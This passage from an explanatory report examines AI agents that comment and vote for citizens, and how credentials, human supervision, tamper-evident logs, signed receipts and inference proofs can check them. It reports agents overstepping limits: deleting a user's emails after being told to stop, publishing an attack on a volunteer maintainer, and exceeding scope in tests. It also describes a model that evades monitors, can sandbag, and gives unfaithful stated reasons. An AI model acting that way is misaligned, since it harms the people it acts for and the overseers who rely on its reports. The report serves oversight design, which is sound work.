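where d is the docket number and H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If she comments twice on one docket, both comments carry the same tag, so the council can count her once. On another docket she gets a different tag, and the council cannot tell that the two belong to the same person. Her app also sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the council that the tag comes from a valid credential without disclosing s or her name.

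A personhood credential proves only that its holder is a real person, but a user can combine it with delegation. If she authorises her agent under the credential's pseudonym, a council collecting comments learns that the agent acts for a real person who has not yet commented. A council that wants to hear only from residents would also need proof that she lives in its area, which she could give without revealing her address.

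The one-person limit depends on the issuers. If three organisations each issue a credential to anyone who qualifies, one person may obtain all three and be counted as three people. Allowing only one issuer would prevent this but would give that organisation the power to decide who can speak.

### What the checks cost

People with no passport, suitable phone or fixed address may be unable to get a credential. Some of them would also gain the most from an agent. *SB 1159* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that AI tools may be especially useful to people with disabilities who face barriers to taking part. A receiving body that adopts credentials therefore needs to keep another route open, such as a paper form or a visit to the office. Paper forms can be forged too, but forging 20,000 of them is slow and expensive.

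Identity checks can also enable surveillance. If the air district had to contact the baker's identity provider each time she commented, the provider would build up a record of her political activity. The district can avoid this by downloading the whole status list, because the provider then never learns whose entry it looked up. Agencies can easily get such details wrong, and few users could tell if they had.

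The loss of anonymous speech is probably the hardest drawback to justify. Under California's Brown Act, which governs local public meetings, people can comment without giving their name or address, and may use an alias. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that opposed SB 1159, told the committee that officials could not accurately tell human comments from artificial ones without intruding on commenters' privacy. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare an inconvenient person to be an AI and ignore her. The legislature still passed the bill, 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026).

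Personhood credentials partly answer this objection because they do not require a name. They cannot protect a tenant whose complaint mentions the leak above her kitchen, because her landlord will know who wrote it even if she uses a pseudonym. Someone who distrusts the issuer may also stay silent, even if the mathematics is sound.

People can also lend or sell their credentials. If each person charged $5, a campaign could rent 10,000 credentials for $50,000, and every one would belong to a real person. Issuers can make this harder by requiring people to renew in person or by tying credentials to a fingerprint, but both measures exclude more people and increase surveillance. Delegation credentials help a little, because a user who can give her agent a narrow permission has less reason to hand over her own credential. However, a buyer could still pay her to sign a narrow permission.

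Finally, a credential cannot show who organised or paid for a campaign. Green found from lobbying disclosures that Chevron gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the quarter when the council campaigned against the water heater rule. The council did not explain what the money was for. Even if every letter had carried a perfect credential, the air district would still have needed those disclosures to learn about the payment.

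### What receiving bodies can do now

Few commenters have any of these credentials yet, so agencies have to rely on simpler checks.

| Check | What it can establish | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation message | Someone with access to the email account approved the text | The campaign or the agent controls the account |
| Verified account | The named person opened the account | She gives her password to an agent |
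| Random sample | Roughly how many comments in a batch lack authority | Too few people reply |
| Disclosure of AI use | That an honest sender used AI | Dishonest senders do not disclose it |

A confirmation message is the easiest way to check both that a person authorised the agent and that they approved what it wrote. Takemura describes how two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, also sent by CiviClick, and learned that the supposed authors knew nothing about them. An agency could automate this check by sending each commenter the full text with a link to confirm it.

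An agency that asks people to confirm their comments must decide how to treat those who do not answer. If the Southern California district had counted only confirmed comments, it would have kept two of the 172 in its survey. People would surely respond more often to a message that arrived within minutes, but the agency would still lose some genuine comments. If it counted every comment unless the named person disowned it, it would keep forgeries sent from addresses that nobody reads. Requiring confirmation seems better when a board will be told how many people object, but a missed confirmation should not matter much when staff read the comments for their arguments.

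AI agents weaken this check because an agent with access to its user's inbox can open the link itself. The agency could send a code to her phone instead, but an agent may be able to read her text messages too. A letter to her home would be harder to intercept, but 20,000 letters at $1 each would cost $20,000.

Both Californian districts are considering replacing email with a web form or portal. The Southern California district may also require everyone to prove that they are human. Planning Magazine quotes planners who suggest lighter checks, such as asking for a ZIP code or letting people comment anonymously after the agency has validated them. Asking for a ZIP code deters careless spam but would not have stopped a campaign that had a database of local residents. Accounts with verified identities protect much better against impersonation by strangers, but they reduce privacy and access,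 as Oakland Privacy warned.

An agency can check a random sample of commenters, which avoids contacting most of them. If 5% of the comments in a batch were unauthorised, the agency would need 59 replies for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At the Southern California reply rate of 2.9%, it would have to contact about 2,030 people. To estimate the share of unauthorised comments to within five percentage points, it might need to contact around 13,000, and non-replies could still bias the estimate. Contacting people within days of their comments, and by telephone as well as email, would help more than a larger sample.

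Even a good sample cannot identify which of the other comments are false. A board that threw out all 20,000 emails because of three denials would also have ignored the two people who confirmed theirs. It could instead keep the arguments on file and disregard the total until staff had checked it.

Disclosure of AI use is the least useful check on whether the user authorised the agent. SB 1159 lets agencies use "disclosure verification tools" to detect AI, but the markings that a companion law requires from AI companies cover images, video and audio, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). These markings will be of little help with an email. Looking for repeated phrases is also becoming less reliable. Wilkins notes in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* that CiviClick advertises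 that it randomises its messages automatically.

An agency would learn more if its form asked who wrote the text, who is submitting it and whether the named person has read this version. An honest user or a well-designed agent could answer in a few seconds, but a campaign that had taken someone's name from a list would have to lie on the record.

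## Supervising the agent while it acts

A credential can confine an agent to one docket, but it can't stop the agent from saying the wrong thing there. Usually only the user can catch such an error before the statement goes out, because nobody else knows what she meant to say.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) studied developers who use software agents and found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the results. A user who relies on review alone learns about a bad comment only after the agency has received it.

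### Five forms of supervision

| Form | Cost in attention | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every act | High, and it grows with each act | Anything she notices in the text | Plausible errors, especially once she tires |
| Approval above a threshold | Moderate | Errors in acts that count as important | Errors in routine acts, and important acts that the software files as routine |
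| Fixed limits on topics and audiences | A few minutes at the start | Acts on the wrong topic or to the wrong audience | A wrong opinion sent to the right place |
| Delay before publication | One look at the queue per delay | Errors she spots in time | Everything, if she doesn't look |
| Stop control | None until she uses it, but she has to be watching | Later errors in a series | The first error, and anything faster than she is |

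If the person is to see every act before it goes out, the delay has to be at least as long as the gap between her checks. If she looks at the queue every evening, a 24-hour delay gives her one chance to stop each act. With a six-hour delay, about three acts in four would go out unseen if the agent works around the clock. Neither delay works for a comment that the agent finishes an hour before the deadline, because the comment would be submitted late.

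A stop control should cut off the agent's access to the user's accounts, because an agent may ignore a message telling it to stop. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she ordered it to stop.

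A user can combine several of these forms. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that sorts acts by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. Software blocks forbidden acts, lets low-risk ones through and sends everything else to a person. The last rule is the most useful for a representative. If the baker's agent tries to invite a journalist to the bakery, which she never thought to forbid, the invitation waits for her approval.

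### A week of 40 acts

Suppose an agent takes 40 actions in a week. Eight are important, such as comments to public bodies and votes on takeovers, and the other 32 are routine forum replies and votes cast under written instructions. The agent gets five actions wrong, two of them important. Suppose the user catches 40% of errors if she spends one minute reviewing each action, and 80% if she spends five. These rates are guesses, but they can be used to compare two schemes that take the same amount of time.

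| | She approves all 40 acts | She approves only the eight weighty acts |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 40 × 1 minute = 40 minutes | 8 × 5 minutes = 40 minutes |
| Weighty errors stopped, out of 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Routine errors stopped, out of 3 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Errors that go out | 3.0 | 3.4 |

Requiring approval for every action stops slightly more errors on average than requiring it only above a threshold, but the threshold stops twice as many of the weighty ones. The threshold is the better choice if a weighty error does more than one and a half times as much harm as a routine one, which it almost certainly does.

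She can improve on both schemes by delaying the 32 routine acts for a day and skimming them at ten seconds each, which adds about five minutes. Even if she catches only one routine error in five, she stops 2.2 errors in total, compared with 2.0 when she approves everything.

The threshold scheme depends on the software to sort acts correctly. If it files one in seven weighty acts as routine, she stops about 1.4 weighty errors instead of 1.6. The other scheme depends on her staying attentive through 40 approvals, and the evidence on that is discouraging.

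### How well people supervise

People who supervise machines are prone to automation bias, trusting a machine's output too readily and checking it too little. They also suffer from approval fatigue, which means that after enough requests they stop reading what they approve.

Yan's experiment comes closest to the situation of an ordinary user. In it, 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry each supervised a simulated agent through 18 acts, such as answering email and arranging an airport trip. Seven of the acts went beyond what the user had asked for, including a public post saying that the user was travelling.

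One group approved every act. Another approved only the ten acts that an AI model had referred to people, including all seven unrequested ones. A third group set its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approve every act | Model refers some acts | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
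| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested acts blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| People who approved the public post when asked | 21% | 30% | 48% |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent acted, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested acts they saw. Perhaps they took each request as proof that the rule was working. The result is somewhat uncertain because Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, and its difference from the group with model referrals was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study was also a simulation, so bad approvals had no real consequences. Participants in all three groups reported high control over the agent,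 so these reports are poor evidence of how much control people actually had.

The group that approved everything spent about eight seconds on each act. At that speed, 40 acts would take a little over five minutes, far less than the 40 minutes allowed in the example above.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is little evidence of poor supervision, since a perfect supervisor would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each one's session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands. They blocked about 17% of those that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked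 89% of the same commands.

If the user in the example caught only 13.6% of errors, reviewing all 40 acts before approving them would stop, on average, fewer than one of the five errors. The testers had less reason to be careful than she does, because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated check, which it made the default for many users that month. Still, the gap is so large that these caveats may not fully explain it.

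The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Plans may need changing more often than single commands do, but people probably also read them more carefully. So a user could have her agent propose a weekly plan listing the debates it would join and the position it would take in each. She could also test her attention by having a second model add one altered draft to those she reviews each week, with software that blocks the draft from being posted even if she approves it. If she approves two of the first four altered drafts, she is reading too fast.

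Better displays may not help people judge an agent's work much more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that browses the web. In one, a participant who used the agent to order a pizza and some side dishes believed its log, which listed three items in the cart when there were only two. Ten of 12 attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium pass ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a clearer display. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

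*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports similar overconfidence in a study of 36 people doing programming tasks. Participants were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure.

Some approval requests also give people too little information to make a judgement. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. A request to approve "FOR on item 4(b)" would be just as uninformative. The request should show the motion, the vote and the part of the profile that the vote relies on.

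People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises to over 40% by a user's 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to monitoring the work, and argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action.

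That argument is convincing for a programmer who sits in front of the screen, but less so for someone who sends an agent to represent her because she is somewhere else. The case for monitoring also assumes that people are willing to do it. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) felt that following an agent too closely turned the user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

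None of this evidence concerns civic use, and all of it except Yan's experiment and the web studies comes from software work. Programmers can test whether their code works and can usually undo a change. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions in its data were irreversible. One example it gives is sending an email to a customer, and most of an AI representative's job is sending messages to other people.

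In one respect, civic users may find supervision easier than programmers do. A user knows her own opinions better than anyone, and can judge a paragraph of plain English faster than a programmer can judge a complicated command. In all three of Yan's groups, people were more likely to block the public post than any other unrequested act.

But many users may never make these decisions. In October, Anthropic announced that its automated check would become the default in most Claude apps, replacing requests to approve each action. The published tests of this check cover only coding, so they don't show whether it would detect a letter that misstates the user's opinion.

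### Watching without a veto

Each student in Andrew Hall's Stanford class could read a private log of their agent's reasoning but could not edit, redirect or veto its decisions. The class gave each agent 100 tokens and put it in a mock legislature to vote on the three shareholder proposals that had divided the students most. Agents could make public statements and pay each other for votes, and software enforced every deal.

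*Training AI to Govern for Us* reports that one student's agent voted against all her preferences and failed to make any deals. She watched this happen but couldn't work out why, because the log showed so little of its reasoning. Another student saw her agent reverse its position on the proposal she cared about most, again without a clear justification.

Three wrong votes out of three could easily be chance. The agents had matched their students 62% of the time in the earlier test. At that rate, an agent would get three votes wrong with probability 0.38³, or about 5.5%, so we would expect this from one or two agents in a class of thirty. The student could not tell from the log whether her agent was malfunctioning or performing at its usual accuracy.

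Watching the agents taught the students things that could improve the next version, but it did not change any votes. The student whose agent switched sides suspected that she had not given it enough personality to hold her position under pressure. Several students noticed agents paying for votes they already had. Another saw his agent sell its vote on the proposal he cared about least and spend the tokens on the other two, which he said was what he would have wanted.

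The chamber updated every three seconds, so a veto would have required giving students time to respond. They would also have had to veto a deal before their agent accepted it, because other agents would have less reason to trade with an agent whose deals could be cancelled afterwards.

### The agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. Willison (2026) reports that the agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the agent claimed in the post that Shambaugh had rejected the code because an AI agent wrote it, and accused him of "gatekeeping".

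The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. The operator's statement, which Shambaugh reproduces in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs and to blog often about its work. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

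The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before it went out. The operator's statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is presumably missing a "not", since the rest of the statement contradicts it. The agent later reported the backlash to the operator, who responded only by telling it to "act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared, and the operator has not explained why. The Decoder reports that the operator apologised to Shambaugh, who calls the apology half-hearted.

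Nobody can verify most of this, because the operator is anonymous and the only activity logs cover what the agent did on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. His evidence includes that the agent was active for 59 hours without a break and produced long posts faster than a person could have. The post attacked Shambaugh himself, but he also presents the evidence against the explanation he favors.

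If the operator's account is true, the main failure was that the agent reported its work on a public blog. The operator wanted the blog in order to follow the agent's work without getting messages from it, and so saw each post no earlier than the public did. Holding posts as private drafts would have prevented the attack if the operator had read them. A rule in the publishing software against posts that name people might have prevented it even if nobody was reading.

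The agent's instruction file included the rule "Don't be an asshole", which should have helped, but it also included "Don't stand down" and an instruction to have strong opinions. The agent had to decide which instruction mattered more when somebody rejected its code.

### Why instructions do not enforce a mandate

Clearer instructions would help, but capable agents sometimes cross explicit limits too. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). If an agent reports its actions poorly, a user who relies on its summaries to supervise it may never learn that it went beyond what she authorised.

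Persistence may be part of the cause. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, and Jain said this was hard to balance against staying within limits. A user who tells her agent to make sure the council hears her is asking for the same persistence.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found related behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. The model carried out unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some of these runs, it had been explicitly told that anything not listed was out of scope. Sometimes it reasoned that an act was out of scope but went ahead anyway, for instance because it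 considered the act harmless. The tests show that a clearly written limit can fail, but 29.2% is not an estimate of how often a representative would exceed its mandate, because OpenAI's standard safeguards were off and the model may have recognised the simulation.

An instruction can fail because the model also takes into account its task, the proposal and other people's posts. Training makes the model likely to follow its user's instruction but does not guarantee it. Enforcing a limit requires separate software between the agent and the outside world. The agent submits each comment to this software, which blocks any comment the rules forbid, regardless of the agent's reasoning. The body receiving the comments can also enforce a limit by checking a credential before it accepts them.

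Such software can make mistakes when it has to interpret what the agent is doing. Yan built a program that intercepts an agent's actions and has a language model sort the tools behind them by consequence, such as spending, sending or deleting. When Yan simulated rules that banned whole categories of action, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and stopped 4% that it should have allowed. Yan concludes that the program is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

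A user should therefore choose limits that need no interpretation wherever she can. "Write only to these three addresses" is easier to enforce than "write only to public bodies". For limits on what the agent says, such as the baker's condition about small bakeries, she still has to read the comment before the agent sends it.

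## Keeping a record that the user can check

Suppose the baker learns in May that the air district has counted her as a supporter of its gas-oven rule, which she opposes. Her profile may have been wrong, somebody else's comment may have steered her agent, or the district may have misfiled what the agent sent. She can't tell which of these happened unless somebody kept a record in March.

### What the record should contain

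This is what a useful entry for her comment might look like.

| Field | Entry 212 |
|---|---|
| Mandate in force | One written comment on docket 27-114, 1 to 30 March 2027 |
| Her instruction | Oppose the rule unless it exempts small bakeries |
| Profile | Version 14, saved 2 March, with a stored copy |
| Material read | Draft rule, staff report and 31 earlier comments, with a copy of each as the agent received it |
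| Model | Name and version, as the provider reports them |
| Instructions | The agent's own, version 6; the provider's, undisclosed |
| Text sent | "I run a bakery with two gas ovens. I oppose this rule unless it exempts bakeries with fewer than ten employees." |
| Approval | Her app signed the text's fingerprint at 19:42 on 9 March |
| Sent | 9 March 2027, 19:43 |
| Receipt | Comment 8,117, received at 19:43 and signed by the district |
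| Agent's explanation (unverified) | New ovens would cost her more than a year's profit |

The agent has to save the profile version it used because profiles change. If a user corrects an error in her profile in April, the current profile will no longer show the error that led to a comment the agent posted in March.

The agent should store the material as it received it, because a page that looks harmless on screen may have a hidden instruction in its code.

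A vote can change even when neither the user nor the agent has done anything. Low and colleagues explain that when somebody adds a new statement to a Habermolt debate, the platform places it in the middle of every earlier participant's ranking so that it can recount the votes. A good record would show which positions in the ranking the agent chose and which the platform filled in.

Emerging standards require less than this. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a September 2026 draft from the IETF, which sets internet standards. The draft requires seven fields in every audit record, including the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A record could apparently meet that standard by showing that the agent submitted a comment, without including the comment's content.

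Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. But as Zhao points out, it doesn't specify which records would settle a given dispute. The article may not apply to AI representatives, depending on how people use them.

Who writes each field also matters. In an example Zhao constructed, an agent's log records that a user confirmed an email in the chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no matching approval, so the only evidence of the confirmation is the agent's own note. The baker's signature is better evidence if her app keeps the signing key where the agent can't use it.

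### How a tamper-evident log works

Whoever runs the agent could rewrite entry 212 after a complaint. A tamper-evident log can't prevent this, but it lets other people detect it.

The log first computes a hash of each entry, which is the kind of fingerprint described earlier for comments. It then chains the entries by including the previous hash in each new one. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that does this with SHA-256, a standard hash function whose output is always 32 bytes long. In simplified form, the hash of entry n is

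hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, eₙ)

where eₙ is the content of the entry and H is the hash function. If the operator changes entry 212, its stored hash no longer matches. If the operator recomputes that hash, entry 213 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

A computer can recompute a few hundred hashes almost instantly, so the operator could still rewrite the whole chain. To prevent this, someone else has to hold a recent hash. If the baker's app saves the latest hash every evening, she can prove it if the operator later changes anything written before that hash was saved. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the more general point that users still have to trust the operator if the operator keeps the only copy of a log.

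Short entries need extra protection, because anyone could compute the hashes of "yes" and "no" and see which one matches the published hash of a vote. The log should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and keep the number private.

Thousands of people want to check that their own comments are in the air district's file. To let them do this, the district can arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree. It hashes each comment, combines neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until one value, the root, is left. It then publishes the root.

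A user whose comment is number 3 of eight needs only three values from the district: the hash of comment 4, the combined hash of comments 1 and 2, and the combined hash of comments 5 to 8. She hashes her own comment and combines the result with each of these in turn. If the final hash matches the published root, her comment is in the tree.

For n comments, she needs at most log₂ n values, rounded up. For 20,000 comments, log₂ n is about 14.3, so 15 values are enough. They take up 480 bytes, less than most comments. If the number of comments doubled, she would need one more value.

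Web browsers already rely on this technique. According to *Right to History* (2026), Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees to protect billions of certificates. These trees also allow a consistency proof, which shows that today's tree still contains everything in yesterday's. The district could still show the baker one root and everyone else another, so it should publish the root where many people will see it, such as in its board meeting agenda.

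The agent's clock is also weak evidence when a comment arrives close to a deadline. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a log that adds a timestamp from a trusted outside service, which could show that the text existed before the deadline.

### The receiving body's receipt

A tamper-evident log can still be false. In *Hearsay* (2026), Dai, Yang and colleagues tested this with a coding agent. They gave its harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its actions, a hash chain over its own log. They made the harness leave out a reply from the model in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the log after the harness wrote it.

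Log entries also go missing by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, failed to record some of the actions the model requested in 19 of 28 ordinary runs. In all 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, only the harness wrote the log.

Reading the log more carefully doesn't help much. The AI reader that was best at telling altered logs from clean ones flagged 49% of the logs the researchers had altered and 5% of the clean ones. Panels of people flagged 37% and 10%. When the researchers compared each log with a separate record kept outside the harness, they caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 clean logs. The logs came from programming tasks, but a log of public comments has the same weakness if the agent's software is its only source.

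A receipt from the air district would give the baker a separate record of her comment. It would list the comment's fingerprint, docket and time of arrival. The district would sign it, so the agent couldn't forge one without the district's private key. The baker could then compare her receipts with her agent's log.

| | The district issued a receipt | The district issued no receipt |
|---|---|---|
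| The agent logged a comment | The comment arrived, and matching fingerprints show that nobody changed it on the way | The agent never sent it, it got lost, or the district failed to acknowledge it |
| The agent logged nothing | The agent acted outside its log, or somebody else used her name | Neither side has any record of a comment |

The receipt has to reach her by a route the agent doesn't control, because otherwise one fault could remove both the log entry and the receipt. The district could send receipts to an address she registered herself, or let her search the docket for every comment under her name or pseudonym.

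A receipt also holds the district to account. If she has a signed receipt but the district can't show that her comment is in its published tree, she can prove that it dropped the comment. (Secret ballots need a different method, because a voter could show such a receipt to someone who is buying votes.)

Proving that an agent misbehaved once is much easier than proving that it never did. A single receipt for a comment that a user didn't approve would disprove a company's claim that its agent sends only approved text. Zhao's analysis implies that to confirm the claim, she would need an independent record of everything the agent sent, including messages to organizations she has never heard of. She could get close to such a record by making the agent send all its messages through an outbox that another company runs, if the agent has no other way to send anything.

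Even a perfect receipt doesn't show that anyone at the district read the comment, or that a summary for the board included it. Beth Simone Noveck argues in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* that when governments use AI to summarise what people tell them, the summary should be traceable to the original evidence. The comment number on a receipt would make that tracing easier.

### Four things a record might prove

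| Claim | Best available evidence | Who has to supply it | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sent this text | Log entry with the agent's signature | Whoever runs the agent | Weak alone, since the agent can sign a text without sending it |
| The district received this text | Signed receipt | The district | Strong |
| This model wrote the text | Hardware attestation or a cryptographic proof | The model's provider | Strong in principle, but seldom practical |
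| The stated reason was the real one | Repeated runs with one fact changed | The user or an auditor | Suggestive at best |

The baker needs only the first two to show what the agent submitted in her name. The third matters because she tested her agent on a particular model, and the test results may no longer apply if the provider switches to another one.

### Proving which model ran

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without telling its customers. It could use a smaller model when demand is high, shorten the model's reasoning, or reuse an answer to a similar question. The customer sees only the text. The provider could sign a statement naming the model, but that statement would come from the party the customer wants to check.

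In hardware attestation, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key from the chip's manufacturer. The user compares this fingerprint with that of the software she expected. The technology is available today, but it works only on certain chips, and she has to trust the manufacturer's keys and software. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company web page, notes that the manufacturer's stated protection for the H100, a common AI chip, does not cover sophisticated physical attacks.

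A cryptographic proof doesn't require trust in any hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It then attaches a proof to each answer, showing that those weights produced the answer from the given prompt.

These proofs used to be impractically slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that zkLLM, an earlier system, would take 18 days to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), in addition to 23 days of preparation.

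They have since become much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, MoonMath.ai, 2026) reports proving a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds. It also describes FlashProve, a competing system from Anthropic that works on a much larger model.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model proved | 32 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters |
| Proving time | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches |
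| Size of one proof | 135 MiB | 18.8 MB |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| What it checks | The whole reply | One token by default |

The two proving times come from different hardware, so they don't show which system is faster. With either system, proving an answer still takes far longer than producing it. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and Song puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs just to read the prompt.

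Solberg estimates that a Sable proof costs 6.4 cents. Proofs for 20,000 comments would cost about $1,280, which an agency or a campaign could probably afford. But they would fill 2.8 terabytes, and one processor core would need more than four days to check them.

A bigger obstacle is that Sable works only for models whose weights are already public, because about 19,000 of its proofs would contain enough information to reconstruct the weights. The provider must also serve a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. In one test, this version's most likely next token differed from the ordinary model's about 14% of the time, so the baker would have to test her agent again on that version.

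Proofs take less work if they cover only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to a whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and later reveals a small part for checking. Song also checks samples and designed the system for the closed models that most people use, but mainly demonstrates it on small open models. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Lowering this limit to a tenth would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much work.

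A proof that the right model ran doesn't show that the model served its user, because the proof would still be valid if a hidden instruction in the docket had misled the model.

### Whether the stated reason was the real one

An agent's written reasons, like the ones that impressed Hall, may not show how it reached its decision. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer.

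*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that a model's chain of thought often leaves out what drove its answer. In one experiment, researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt and asked models to justify their choices. The models usually chose the suggested answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

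In another study, researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model partly used a shortcut based on the rough size of the two numbers. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

The baker's agent could make the same kind of mistake. If it took its argument about oven prices from another comment, it might still say that it was thinking of her profits.

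These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the tests may exaggerate the problem. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) mentions a possible reason: a model with limited room to write may leave out an influence to save space. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) adds that models trained to reason give more faithful accounts than others, though their accounts are still far from perfect.

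The type of question matters too. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research finding that written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. A model may also keep writing reasons long after it has settled on an answer. It may need to write out a long calculation, but it can say yes or no to an oven rule without writing anything first. If the research applies to votes, the reasons an AI representative records may be a poor guide to how it decided.

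Newer models may also be harder to check in this way. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said that the model's monitorability, or how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning, was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra's model card calls the change a "substantial decrease", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. It could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks.

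These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and says the model breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. Monitorability also differs from truthfulness about reasons, so a model that can conceal sabotage when told to might still explain a routine vote accurately. The statement is therefore a good reason not to treat Astra's reasoning as proof, but it doesn't show that the model's explanations are usually false.

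Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes text through the same layers of the network repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts are more worried that other companies will take this design further and build models whose reasoning nobody can read.

The baker can test a reason her agent gives by changing the fact it cites. Suppose the agent says it opposed the rule because the rule doesn't exempt small bakeries. She adds an exemption to a copy of the rule and has the agent decide ten times on each version. If it opposes the original every time and supports the altered version nine times, the exemption clearly matters. If it opposes both versions every time, the missing exemption probably didn't decide its answer.

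The test doesn't rule out other influences on the agent, and she needs the saved profile, instructions and material to repeat the decision. The provider may also have retired the model by May. Still, she learns more from the result than from asking the agent again whether it meant what it wrote.

### Who may read the record

The record that lets the baker check her agent also contains her political opinions. Her profile may be more sensitive than her comments, because it includes views she never chose to publish. EU data protection law gives special protection to information about political opinions, and normally forbids companies to process it without explicit consent or another specific legal ground.

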